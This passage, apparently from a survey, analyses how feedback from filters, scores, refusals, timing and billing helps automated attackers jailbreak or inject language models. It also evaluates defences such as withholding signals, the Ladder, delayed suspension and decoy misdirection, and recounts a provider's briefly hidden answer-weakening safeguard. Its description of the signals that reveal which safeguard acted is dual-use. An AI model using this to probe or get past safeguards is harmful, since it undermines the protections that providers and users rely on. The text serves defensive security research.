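Once an attacker has found a working sequence of texts, they need much less feedback to use it again. Jain and colleagues recorded 62 successful sequences and replayed them, unchanged, in new sessions. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the original target but only 12% of the time against the other two models, although sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 replays on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hiding feedback after an attacker has found a working sequence would therefore do little to protect the model they found it on.

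Wallace and colleagues had GPT-5.5 attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, with and without access to the target. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without testing it, its attacks did about as well on average as those from human competitors. When it could test attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting one, it did considerably better.

With this access, GPT-5.5 could make more attempts, use the results to improve them, and submit the one that had worked best. Even an attacker who never revised anything would benefit from testing a hundred texts and submitting the most successful one. The experiment shows how much access to a target helps an attacker, which is often what a defender needs to know, but not how much of that help comes from revision.

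GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI trained with this kind of access, did better still. OpenAI reports that it succeeded on 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The human figure is surprisingly low, given how often competitors eventually succeed when they can keep trying. It may be an average over individual attacks, while GPT-Red could test its attack repeatedly before submitting it. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

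Training also improved how well the attacker used its queries. With the same number of tests, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5, and it tended to run more tests. In another comparison, both models received feedback while attacking a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios, and both could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks because it used the feedback better.

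To find a four-digit PIN that a model was supposed to keep secret, GPT-Red learned to use questions that divided the remaining possibilities into groups. This resembles the search through a million candidates described earlier. Guessing the 10,000 possible PINs one at a time would take about 5,000 attempts on average. If each reply reliably ruled out half of the remaining PINs, 14 questions would be enough.

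GPT-Red also attacked a real agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. Wallace and colleagues first gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulated version to test messages on. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

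The vending-machine test did not include a run without practice, so GPT-Red might have succeeded anyway. The test does show that an attack practised on a replica can work on a real system. Because the practice took place on the replica, the operator could not have prevented it by limiting what the real machine revealed.

Even with good access, GPT-Red had a success rate below 4% in the competition scenarios against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks. The rate was this low even without the additional protections that OpenAI uses in its products. As with the trained CoER agent, feedback helps much less when the target rarely makes a mistake.

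### Fixed attacks against determined attackers

The best-known results on adaptive attacks are the hardest to interpret as evidence about feedback. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, which included special prompts, additional training, filters that look for attacks, and secret checks that should fail when an injection is present. Previously reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks raised them above 90% in most cases.

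Three of the defences rely on prompts. RPO adds an automatically optimised prompt to block jailbreaks, and the attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran against it succeeded at least 96% of the time. The other two are meant to stop prompt injections. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The detailed results vary considerably between models. The table shows two of the four they tested, GPT-5 mini and Meta-SecAlign 70B, a larger version of the injection-resistant model mentioned earlier.

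| Model | Defence | One fixed template | Search with up to 800 queries | Median queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | Prompt sandwiching | 4% | 99% | 37 |
| GPT-5 mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | Prompt sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |

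The rise from about 1% to nearly 100% was on Meta-SecAlign. On GPT-5 mini, the same search succeeded in only about half to three-quarters of cases, although Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would raise the success rate. The gap between the fixed template and the search is large on both models, but the two columns differ in several ways besides feedback.

The most obvious difference is that the fixed template had one attempt at each case, while the search had up to 800. If a template had an independent 1% chance of success on every attempt, repeating it 800 times would almost always succeed without any feedback. But it would need 69 attempts to reach an even chance of success, compared with the search's median of 37, so the search was faster even under this assumption, which favors the template. In practice, a template that fails once on a case is likely to fail again, so blind repetition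 would probably do much worse. Nasr and colleagues did not test repeated templates.

The search's success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues suspect that an attacker with more queries would do better to run several searches in parallel than one long one. An attacker who has learned a lot from one line of attack may be stuck with it, while starting over requires only more attempts.

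The attackers also knew more about the defences. In the reinforcement learning attacks, the attacking model received the part of each paper that described how the defence worked. MELON, one of the defences, runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. With Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded on 76% of cases when the attacker did not know about this check and on 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of the paper and its implementation. The attacker could query the target in both cases, so the additional 19 percentage points came from information about the defence that the attacker did not have to learn from the target's replies.

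The attackers also differed in skill. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, while the template was standard benchmark text that nobody had adapted to the defence. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. People succeeded even though the organisers had not told them which defences they might face.

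The human result of 100% also reflects a very large number of attempts. Hundreds of people could work on the same scenario, and it counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. Individual submissions rarely worked. Against GPT-5 mini with prompt sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did. At a 0.2% success rate, about 350 submissions would give a 50% chance of at least one success, even if attackers learned nothing from earlier ones. That is a small number of submissions for a crowd competing for $20,000 in prizes.

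Jain and colleagues organised a competition that better isolates the effect of attacker skill. Teams wrote attacking programs around the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and each program had up to ten rounds per contest. The programs' success rates differed by 23 percentage points, so an experiment that changes both the attacker and the feedback could show a gap that large even if the feedback had no effect.

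## Withholding and coarsening what the system reveals

A provider that cannot make its model refuse every attack can still control how much an attacker learns from each reply. It can withhold a signal or make it coarser, for example by reporting "high" instead of a score of 0.83. But attackers and legitimate users mostly share one interface, so legitimate users usually lose the same information.

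### Scores, losses and reasoning

Experimental results on how much log-probabilities help attackers range from a roughly tenfold reduction in queries to no benefit. Developers use these scores to estimate a model's confidence and rank possible answers, so removing them would make those tasks harder and might not hinder attackers.

One documented change to this signal followed research on copying models, not on jailbreaks. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that combined log-probabilities with a setting that lets developers make chosen tokens more likely. The attack recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make it harder. The attack needed both features together, so a provider could block the combination and still offer each one separately.

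Fine-tuning services can leak similar information. These services let customers train a provider's model further on their own examples and report the training loss, which is higher when the model finds the desired answer less likely. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used the losses from Google's Gemini service to guide a search for prompt injections, and succeeded in 65% to 82% of cases on a standard benchmark. Hiding log-probabilities achieves little if the same provider reports exact losses elsewhere. Developers need the loss to see whether training is working, but a provider could report only an average over many examples. Averaging may not hide much, though, because customers choose the examples.

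An attacker can use a filter's score to see whether a revision came closer to passing. Developers can use the same score to set their own thresholds, so that a children's app can be stricter than a medical one. OpenAI's content filter, which Hayase and colleagues attacked, returned these scores. By contrast, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes refusals that come with a policy category and a short explanation but no score.

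Reasoning traces gave attackers the largest saving in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments. Anthropic now refuses requests for a model to reproduce its internal reasoning in an answer, and offers developers a summary instead. Many developers of ordinary software ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers, and they have to rewrite those prompts. People who want to check an answer also see less of how the model reached it. Kaneko and Baldwin compared full traces with none, so their results don't show how much a summary would help an attacker.

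### What a refusal gives away

Anthropic's refusals give either one of five policy areas, such as cybersecurity or biology, or no category. These six possible outcomes can convey at most 2.6 bits of information. Attackers probably learn much less than that, because they usually know what they asked about. The category is more useful to a developer whose harmless request triggered a filter, since it indicates whether to rewrite the prompt or try another model.

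Attackers are less likely to know which safeguard stopped them when the system reveals less. Many providers put one filter before the model and another after it, and also train the model to refuse. Suppose each of the three safeguards independently stops 19 out of 20 variations of an attack. An attacker who sees only whether an attempt worked needs 8,000 attempts on average, but one who can see which safeguard acted, and can work on each separately, needs about 60.

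*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises providers to make all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write the refusal when a filter blocks a request. At the time, Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had acted, and attackers could infer this for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. Anthropic has since followed the advice only partly. Its filters and its models' own refusals now produce the same stop reason, but Anthropic tells developers that the category field shows which filter blocked a request.

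Response time can reveal the same thing, as it did with the padding oracle. A filter that blocks a request before the model starts can reply sooner than one that checks a finished answer. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), a summary for the research organisation FAR.AI, McKenzie and colleagues recommend consistent response times as well as consistent formats. A provider can keep response times consistent by running every stage even after an early one has flagged the request, but it then pays for answers nobody will see, and wrongly blocked users wait longer for a refusal.

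Billing can also leak information. Anthropic charges for refusals in biology, AI development and reasoning extraction even when the model has produced no output, but not for those in cybersecurity. If Anthropic hid a refusal's category, customers could still partly infer it from their bills.

The point at which an answer stops is another clue. Many services stream text to the user as the model writes it, and a filter may intervene partway through. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the stream then ends with a refusal, a category and an explanation. The attacker learns roughly where the answer became unacceptable and keeps the text up to that point. A provider could hold back every answer until its filters had checked the whole text, but then all users would wait, and the response might still reveal how far the model got. When a filter interrupts a non-streamed answer from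 Anthropic and a fallback model takes over, the response omits the partial text but still reports how many tokens it contained.

### Minimising what the best attacker can learn

A provider has to weigh all these signals together. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, express the choice as an optimisation problem. A design d includes everything the provider controls, such as the system prompt, filters, tool permissions and rate limits. Its score depends on the worst attacker α who stays within a given budget:

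score(d) = max over α of [P(failure) + λ1 · I(Ξ; Z) + λ2 · cost(d)]

P(failure) is the chance that at least one attempt in a session succeeds. Ξ stands for hidden facts about the system that would help an attacker, such as which filters are weak, and Z stands for everything the attacker observes. The mutual information between them, I(Ξ; Z), measures leakage, and λ1 and λ2 set how much leakage and cost count toward the score. Among designs that are useful enough to legitimate users, the provider chooses the one with the lowest score.

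Suppose three styles of refusal cost the same and are equally likely to fail. A full explanation leaks 3 bits per session and scores 0.95 for usefulness, naming the policy area leaks 1.5 bits and scores 0.92, and a bare refusal leaks 1 bit and scores 0.85. If the minimum usefulness is 0.9, the provider should name the policy area. Without a minimum, the provider would do best to refuse every request, which leaks nothing and never fails.

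The worst-case attacker in this formula adapts to each reply, so P(failure) already includes the benefit of anything learned and used within the session. The information term therefore mainly penalises what attackers learn and then use in a later session or share with others. That knowledge matters, but it is hard to say how large a risk of failure should count as equal to one bit of it.

Dutta and colleagues point out that a refusal's wording reveals nothing about Ξ if the provider draws it from the same set of texts regardless of what caused the refusal. The attacker still learns that the system refused, which can provide up to one bit of information, enough to halve a list of candidates.

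Limiting the number of attempts caps the total information leaked. If no reply can leak more than 0.05 bits, 100 replies leak at most 5 bits. This bound holds only if 0.05 bits is the maximum at every stage of the search, not just at the start.

Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the information terms are hard to estimate and that someone has to decide what belongs in Ξ. Their experiments concern agents that ask clarifying questions, and none involve attacks. The formula is a useful list of what a provider should weigh, but a provider could not simply calculate the answer from it.

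### The Ladder: reporting only clear improvements

Organisers of machine learning contests have had to limit feedback for years. Competitors predict the secret labels of a test set, and a public leaderboard shows how well each submission did on part of that set. A competitor can submit many times and keep whatever scores well, fitting their predictions to the secret labels without building a better model. Kaggle, which hosts such contests, limited how often people could submit and rounded their scores.

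Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a different rule. Let R be the error rate currently on display and η a step size that the organiser chooses. When a new submission arrives:

- If its error rate is below R − η, the leaderboard shows the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, the leaderboard shows R again.

The table applies this rule with a step size of one percentage point.

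| Submission | Actual error rate | The Ladder shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 30% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 30% |
| 4 | 28.7% | 29% |
| 5 | 28.2% | 29% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 27% |

The competitor can't tell that submission 2 was slightly better than submission 1, or that submission 3 was worse. Each change lowers the displayed rate by at least one point, so one who starts at 30% can see at most 30 more changes, no matter how often they submit.

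Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's error is very likely to be at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), a limit that grows only with the logarithm of k. Under Kaggle's rule, an attacker could create an error on the order of √(k/n), so four times as many submissions would double it.

Blum and Hardt also simulated an attacker who submitted random labels and combined the better-scoring submissions by majority vote. The leaderboard scored submissions on 4,000 labels, and another 8,000 served as a check. The combined submission was wrong about half the time on those 8,000, no better than guessing, but Kaggle's rule gave it a much better score. The Ladder's score stayed within the range expected by chance, even though they adapted the attack to it.

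Rounding scores is not enough alone to stop the attack on Kaggle's rule. According to their proof, the attack still works when the organiser rounds to the nearest 1/√n, about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Random submissions differ by about that much by chance, so the rounded scores still show which ones did better.

Honest competitors lose little under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, using a version that sets its own step size from the normal variation in scores. The rankings barely changed, with only a few swaps in the top ten.

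The basic version assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one competitor holds. Blum and Hardt also describe a version that tracks each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team and doesn't need the one-account assumption.

A provider could apply the Ladder's rule to a filter's score and show a customer a new value only after a clear improvement. This would hide the small gains that step-by-step searches rely on. But the Ladder keeps the displayed score accurate and does not stop anyone from improving it, so an attacker would still see large gains. It also cannot hide a successful jailbreak from someone who reads the answer. The Ladder seems better suited to safety benchmarks with secret test sets, where outsiders need a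 score and developers might overfit to it.

### Delayed enforcement

Providers can also delay the penalty for an attack by recording the violation and suspending the account days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists retroactive analysis of misuse patterns among the model's safeguards, alongside filters that act immediately.

An attacker who makes 100 attempts under immediate enforcement gets up to 100 separate answers about what the provider detects. If the provider instead suspends the account a week later, the attacker learns only that it detected something. If a single attempt was responsible, finding it would take at least seven more yes-or-no results, each of which may get another account suspended. An attacker with many accounts can run those tests at the same time, so the delay works best when accounts are hard to obtain.

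In the meantime, the attacker keeps everything the model has produced. Delay is therefore a poor response when one answer could do serious harm. A provider can block dangerous answers at once and delay only the suspension, but then each block gives the attacker immediate feedback. Delay also hurts people the provider suspends by mistake, because they can't easily tell which request caused the suspension or explain it in an appeal.

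### The switch to a weaker model in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic went further and briefly hid from users that a safeguard had acted. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with filters for several risky subjects. The system openly passed requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. For requests about frontier AI development, such as infrastructure for training large models, it weakened Fable's own answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

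Researchers and developers objected within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change on 11 June. Flagged requests about AI development now go to a Claude Opus model, as in the other two areas.

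Anthropic now tells users about every such switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, people using its apps see a notice and a label naming the model that wrote the response. The same is true for the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Developers using the programming interface get a refusal with a category by default. If they turn on automatic fallback, the response identifies the model that answered.

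The notice shows an attacker whether a filter acted on each attempt. Anthropic gave this as a reason for hiding the safeguard, in a statement copied in frb's forum post *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Visible safeguards must be robust because attackers can probe them, and making them robust takes time. Invisible ones can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. The hidden safeguard resembled misdirection, in which a system answers a detected attack with harmless text made to look like success, but it also affected legitimate researchers.

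Anthropic's cybersecurity filters, which were visible from the start, show how making filters harder to bypass can block more legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately made them block many requests that were probably harmless. After researchers at Amazon found a way around them, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops that technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more routine coding and debugging. Its biology filters are so broad that it advises professional researchers and drug developers not to rely on Fable. Anthropic defends this trade-off by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

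Hidden errors are worse for the people they affect, even if there are fewer of them. Someone who gets a quietly weakened answer may trust it, whereas a notice would let them edit the request, use another model or report a mistake. Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to make its filters more precise, so hiding a safeguard also deprives the provider of feedback.

Outside evaluators have a similar problem. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that researchers feared hidden degradation would distort evaluations. If a test included AI development tasks, an evaluator might mistake the safeguard's effect for a limit of the model's ability. With visible fallback, the evaluator can count those answers separately.

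### Is secrecy security?

The dispute over Fable 5 resembles an old argument in cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key much faster than a whole system. By this standard, a provider should assume that attackers know how its filters work.

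Hiding signals has also failed before. Attackers without gradients or log-probabilities used labels or comparisons instead, because the underlying weakness remained.

But Kerckhoffs's principle is an argument against relying on a secret design, not against limiting what each reply reveals. Blum and Hardt published the Ladder's rule, and their guarantee holds for competitors who know it. Vaudenay's remedy for the padding oracle also works when attackers understand it. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 is harder to defend on these grounds. Anthropic had disclosed that it existed, but chose a hidden safeguard partly because one that attackers could not easily probe did not have to be as robust.

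Withholding feedback helps in practice because attackers have limited time and money. Hiding the scores raised the cost of Ilyas and colleagues' image attack from tens of dollars to thousands. The higher price would deter many casual attackers but not a well-funded group, and the extra queries give the defender more chances to notice the attack.

Making attacks more expensive to find helps defenders less when attackers can reuse them. If one person spends thousands of dollars finding a jailbreak that works for everyone and then publishes it, others can use it for almost nothing. Withholding feedback is more useful when attackers have to adapt each attack to its target. However, it does little against attackers who can practise on a good replica of the target.

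The same restrictions make testing more expensive for outside researchers. If they have only an ordinary user's feedback and a small budget, their failure to break a system is weaker evidence that it is secure. A provider can reduce this problem by giving testers more access than the public. For example, Anthropic let researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test Fable's cybersecurity safeguards before and after the June update, and has promised government partners early access to future models and their safeguards. Independent researchers can submit jailbreaks through a reporting programme, but that helps only after they have found one.

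## The attacker's judge, and defences that give it false signals

Withholding signals gives the attacker less information, but the information that remains is accurate. A provider that uses misdirection responds to a detected attack with a fake success, so that the attacker stops searching or draws the wrong conclusion. Whether misdirection works depends on how attackers decide that an attempt succeeded.

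### How attack programs recognise success

An automated attack can collect thousands of replies, more than its operator can read, so it relies on a judge to decide which attempts succeeded. The simplest judge searches each reply for common refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success. Other judges are classifiers trained on labelled examples, or general language models that grade each reply against written criteria.

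Refusals are fairly easy to recognise because models tend to refuse in similar words. But checking that an answer is correct and usable may take expert knowledge or a practical test, so judges often rely on signs of cooperation, such as a helpful tone or a list of steps.

Researchers have found high error rates in every kind of judge. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares six judges with the majority vote of three experts. A rule-based judge counted 23% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, and a trained classifier missed 74% of the real jailbreaks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tests judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. A dedicated classifier found 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general models flagged fewer harmless replies but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones.

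Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By their counts, only about 22% were harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies). On a balanced sample of these replies, four other judges did barely better than chance. They would do better on replies in general, because this sample left out clear refusals. But an attacker most needs a judge's help with replies that aren't clear refusals.

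Such errors can mislead attackers even when nobody intends them to. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' tests, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest after they corrected for false positives. That attack can try up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake.

In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested the weakness directly. They had a model write decoys, which stay on the topic of a harmful request and look harmful but are no use to anyone. The table shows how often each judge flagged 1,000 decoys and 1,000 genuinely harmful replies.

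| Judge | Harmful replies flagged | Decoys flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 96% | 91% |
| StrongREJECT | 94% | 84% |
| WildGuard | 92% | 95% |
| JailJudge | 92% | 93% |
| A reasoning model told to look for usable content and decoys | 78% | 36% |

The four standard judges could hardly tell the harmful replies from the decoys, but people rated the harmful replies 3.4 for usability and the decoys 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 4.

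### Faster searches with a more detailed judge

A judge can also give an attacker more than a verdict. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, built an attack around a judge that estimates whether a reply refuses, complies or does something in between, and rates how relevant, specific and complete it is. The main score is

score = P(the reply engages with the request) × specificity

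Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so a cooperative but empty reply scores close to zero. The attacking model receives this score on a scale from 1 to 10, along with a sentence about the reply's main weakness. If an attempt is the best so far and the target engaged with the request, the program tries to improve whichever is weaker, specificity or completeness. Otherwise it changes its approach.

Tan and colleagues compared the attack with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds and reuses a library of strategies. Each attack had ten queries per request.

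| Targets and requests | Detailed judge | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, AdvBench | 84% | 73% | 59% | 60% |
| Five open models, MaliciousInstruct | 95% | 87% | 79% | 72% |
| Three closed models, AdvBench | 54% | 48% | 21% | 23% |

With five queries, the new attack's success rate was 12 to 14 percentage points higher than the best alternative's on three of the open models. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant target, its success rate was 14% with five queries and 31% with forty.

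These results do not show how much the detailed feedback contributed. The four attacks differ in their search strategies as well as their judges, and Tan and colleagues did not test their own strategy with a plain score as the only feedback. The limit of ten queries may also have disadvantaged PAIR, which ran 30 parallel lines of attack and so may have had little chance to revise any of them. The closed models tested were all small versions.

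A provider can't switch off this feedback because it comes from the attacker's own judge, but the provider can change the text that the judge reads.

### A model of blocking and misdirection

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, compare two responses to a detected attack: blocking it with a refusal, or sending a decoy. Their attacker makes N attempts, keeps the replies that a judge accepts, and checks up to K of those by hand. The attack succeeds if at least one checked reply is genuinely harmful. Three probabilities matter:

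- d, the chance that the defence misses a harmful answer
- j, the chance that the attacker's judge misses a genuine success
- f, the chance that a decoy fools the judge

They assume the worst case for the defender, in which every attempt would get a harmful answer unless the defence intervened. They also assume that the judge always recognises a refusal.

Under blocking, an attempt produces a success that the attacker notices only if the defence misses it and the judge doesn't. The probability of this is d(1 − j). If attempts are independent, the repetition formula gives the chance of at least one such success:

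1 − (1 − d(1 − j))^N

If the defence misses 5% of harmful answers and the judge misses 10% of successes, each attempt works with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. The attacker then has a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and this chance approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. Soosahabi and Namsani prove that it approaches 1 even if the attempts are not independent, as long as the chance of finding a candidate never falls below some fixed positive value.

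Soosahabi and Namsani attribute the result to useful feedback from refusals. But the attacker in the formula never improves an attempt, so the refusals only make failures easy to discard.

Now suppose the system sends a decoy whenever it detects an attack, and decoys fool the judge half the time. Each attempt has three possible results.

| Result | Probability | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts a genuinely harmful answer | d(1 − j) | 4.5% |
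| The judge accepts a decoy | (1 − d)f | 47.5% |
| The judge accepts nothing | the remainder | 48% |

The judge accepts 52% of replies, but only a small share s of those are genuine:

s = d(1 − j) / (d(1 − j) + (1 − d)f) = 4.5 / 52 ≈ 8.7%

With K manual checks, the attacker's chance of success is at most 1 − (1 − s)^K, or about 9% with one check and 60% with ten. More attempts don't raise this limit, because they add genuine successes and decoys in the same proportion.

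The cap limits an attacker who can make only a few checks. One who checks every accepted reply succeeds as often as under blocking. In the example, this attacker needs about 22 attempts on average under either defence, but misdirection raises the number of checks from one to about 12. How much harder misdirection makes the search therefore depends on how much work each check takes. An attacker might give up if each of the 12 checks required a laboratory test, but not if each only required a glance at a screen. K also applies to a single round of the attack, so an attacker who runs several rounds gets more checks.

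The worst-case assumption makes blocking look weaker than it usually is, because it leaves out the judge's ordinary mistakes. Decoys add much less when an attacker's judge is already poor. For example, suppose that only 10% of attempts would get a harmful answer without the defence, that the judge wrongly accepts 10% of ordinary harmless replies, and that the defence wrongly stops 1% of them. Under blocking, only 4.8% of the replies the judge accepts are actually harmful, and misdirection lowers this to 3.1%.

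### Tests against complete attack programs

Soosahabi and Namsani's decoys open in a cooperative tone, continue with text that a small model expands from the shuffled words of the request, and end with a question about details. Six judge set-ups accepted between 43% and 98% of these decoys on average, and missed 1% to 21% of harmful answers. The closing question noticeably raised the decoys' scores from the one judge it was tested on. Asking a model with its refusals removed to write a misleading answer directly was riskier, because the model sometimes wrote a harmful one.

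The researchers then ran three attack programs on 50 harmful requests each. The targets were Vicuna-13B, an old open model, and a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed, both behind the same filter. Two other models checked the non-decoy replies that the attack programs had counted as successes, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand.

| Attack and target | Blocking: claimed | Blocking: genuine | Misdirection: claimed | Misdirection: genuine |
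|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz, Vicuna | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz, Llama 3 | 22 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 8 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| PAIR, Llama 3 | 12 | 5 | 47 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama 3 | 13 | 8 | 26 | 0 |

Misdirection almost eliminated genuine successes, but mostly because the attack programs stopped too early. Each program ends its search at the first response it classifies as a success. GPTFuzz, a fuzzing attack, stopped after 6 or 7 rounds on average under misdirection, compared with 34 to 38 under blocking. An attacker who checked the result, found it was a decoy and resumed the search would have had many more chances to succeed, but the researchers did not test this.

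AutoDAN-Turbo behaved differently on Vicuna. It accepted only five decoys and ran almost to its limit, yet had no genuine successes. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest that false scores led it to choose poor strategies. This is plausible, but the fall from three successes to none could also be due to chance.

Another test used a version of PAIR that expected decoys. Its judge was told to give low scores to cooperative but useless replies, and the program sent each apparently successful prompt three times and required two of the replies to pass. On Vicuna, it claimed success on 37 of 50 requests, but 35 of those were decoys. It therefore had 2 genuine successes, compared with none for ordinary PAIR and 5 for the same program when the defence used blocking instead of decoys. Knowing about the defence helped only slightly, although this program, like ordinary PAIR, stopped at its first claimed success.

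### ProAct and related designs

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, by Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), describes a similar defence called ProAct. It starts when the target model refuses a request. A second model receives only a short summary of the topic and writes a decoy, often meaningless code that supposedly contains the answer in encoded form. A third model stands in for the attacker's judge. If the decoy doesn't fool the third model, the second model receives its reasons and tries again.

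Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six target models and four sets of harmful requests. The table shows success rates averaged over all 24 combinations.

| Attack | Without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 1% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% |

PAIR, TAP and DAGR send single messages, while X-Teaming builds up to its goal over a conversation. ProAct was least effective against X-Teaming, perhaps because its early messages seem harmless and give the model no reason to refuse. Combining ProAct with a filter on the model's answers worked much better. On GPT-4.1 mini, X-Teaming succeeded on 8% to 26% of requests against the filter alone and on at most 2% against both.

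Zhao and colleagues took the success rates from the attack programs' own reports, although ProAct works by making those reports wrong. They do not explain how they separated real successes from decoys, so their figures are less reliable than Soosahabi and Namsani's. On one set of requests, they attribute about 70% of successful defences to decoys that ended the search early, so an attacker who kept searching would probably do better against ProAct too.

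The paper also argues that attackers can use refusals to improve their attacks. Against an input filter, PAIR's cumulative success rate rose from 12% at the first step to 100% at the fifth. But these figures cover only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the last one had to be 100%. Repeated attempts would also have produced some of the rise even without feedback from refusals.

Some defences are designed to prolong an attack rather than end it. *HoneyTrap* (2026) uses a model instructed to make attackers think they are about to succeed. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) uses decoys to draw out an attacker's intentions, and scores each decoy on how attractive it is to attackers and how dangerous its content is.

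All of these defences depend on detecting the attack. Simko and colleagues instead try to make the answers that get past a defence less useful. They train the model to avoid both harmful answers and decoys, but to prefer a decoy to a harmful answer. They tested this with two existing defences on two small models, against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker's success rate, averaged over several judges, fell by 18 to 21 percentage points in three of the four cases and rose by 7 in the fourth. On one of the models, people also rated the remaining harmful answers as clearly less usable. Scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by at most about 1.5 points.

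### Random noise

Adding random noise to a system's responses is a milder way to give attackers unreliable feedback. Researchers developed this defence for image classifiers. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) added a little noise to every image before classifying it. Attackers who search step by step compare the scores of two almost identical images, and the noise can hide the small difference between the scores. In their tests, the noise neutralised most of the attacks and barely affected the classifier's accuracy.

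Attackers can remove much of the noise by sending the same input repeatedly and averaging the scores. If the noise in one score has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n scores has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Suppose σ is 0.05 and a change to the input improves the true score by 0.01. To reduce the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages to 0.005, half the improvement, the attacker needs about 200 queries for each version, or 400 in all.

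A larger change to the input lets the attacker compare versions with far fewer queries. If the true score improves by 0.1, two queries per version give the same relative precision. The protection therefore depends on the size of the defender's noise relative to the attacker's changes, as Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) show in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. More noise gives more protection but makes the classifier less accurate, so they also train the classifier on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise.

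A provider could prevent this kind of averaging by always returning the same noisy score for the same input, but an attacker could then average the scores of slightly different inputs. Randomness in a language model's responses can even help a jailbreaker, since each time they resend a prompt they get another chance of success.

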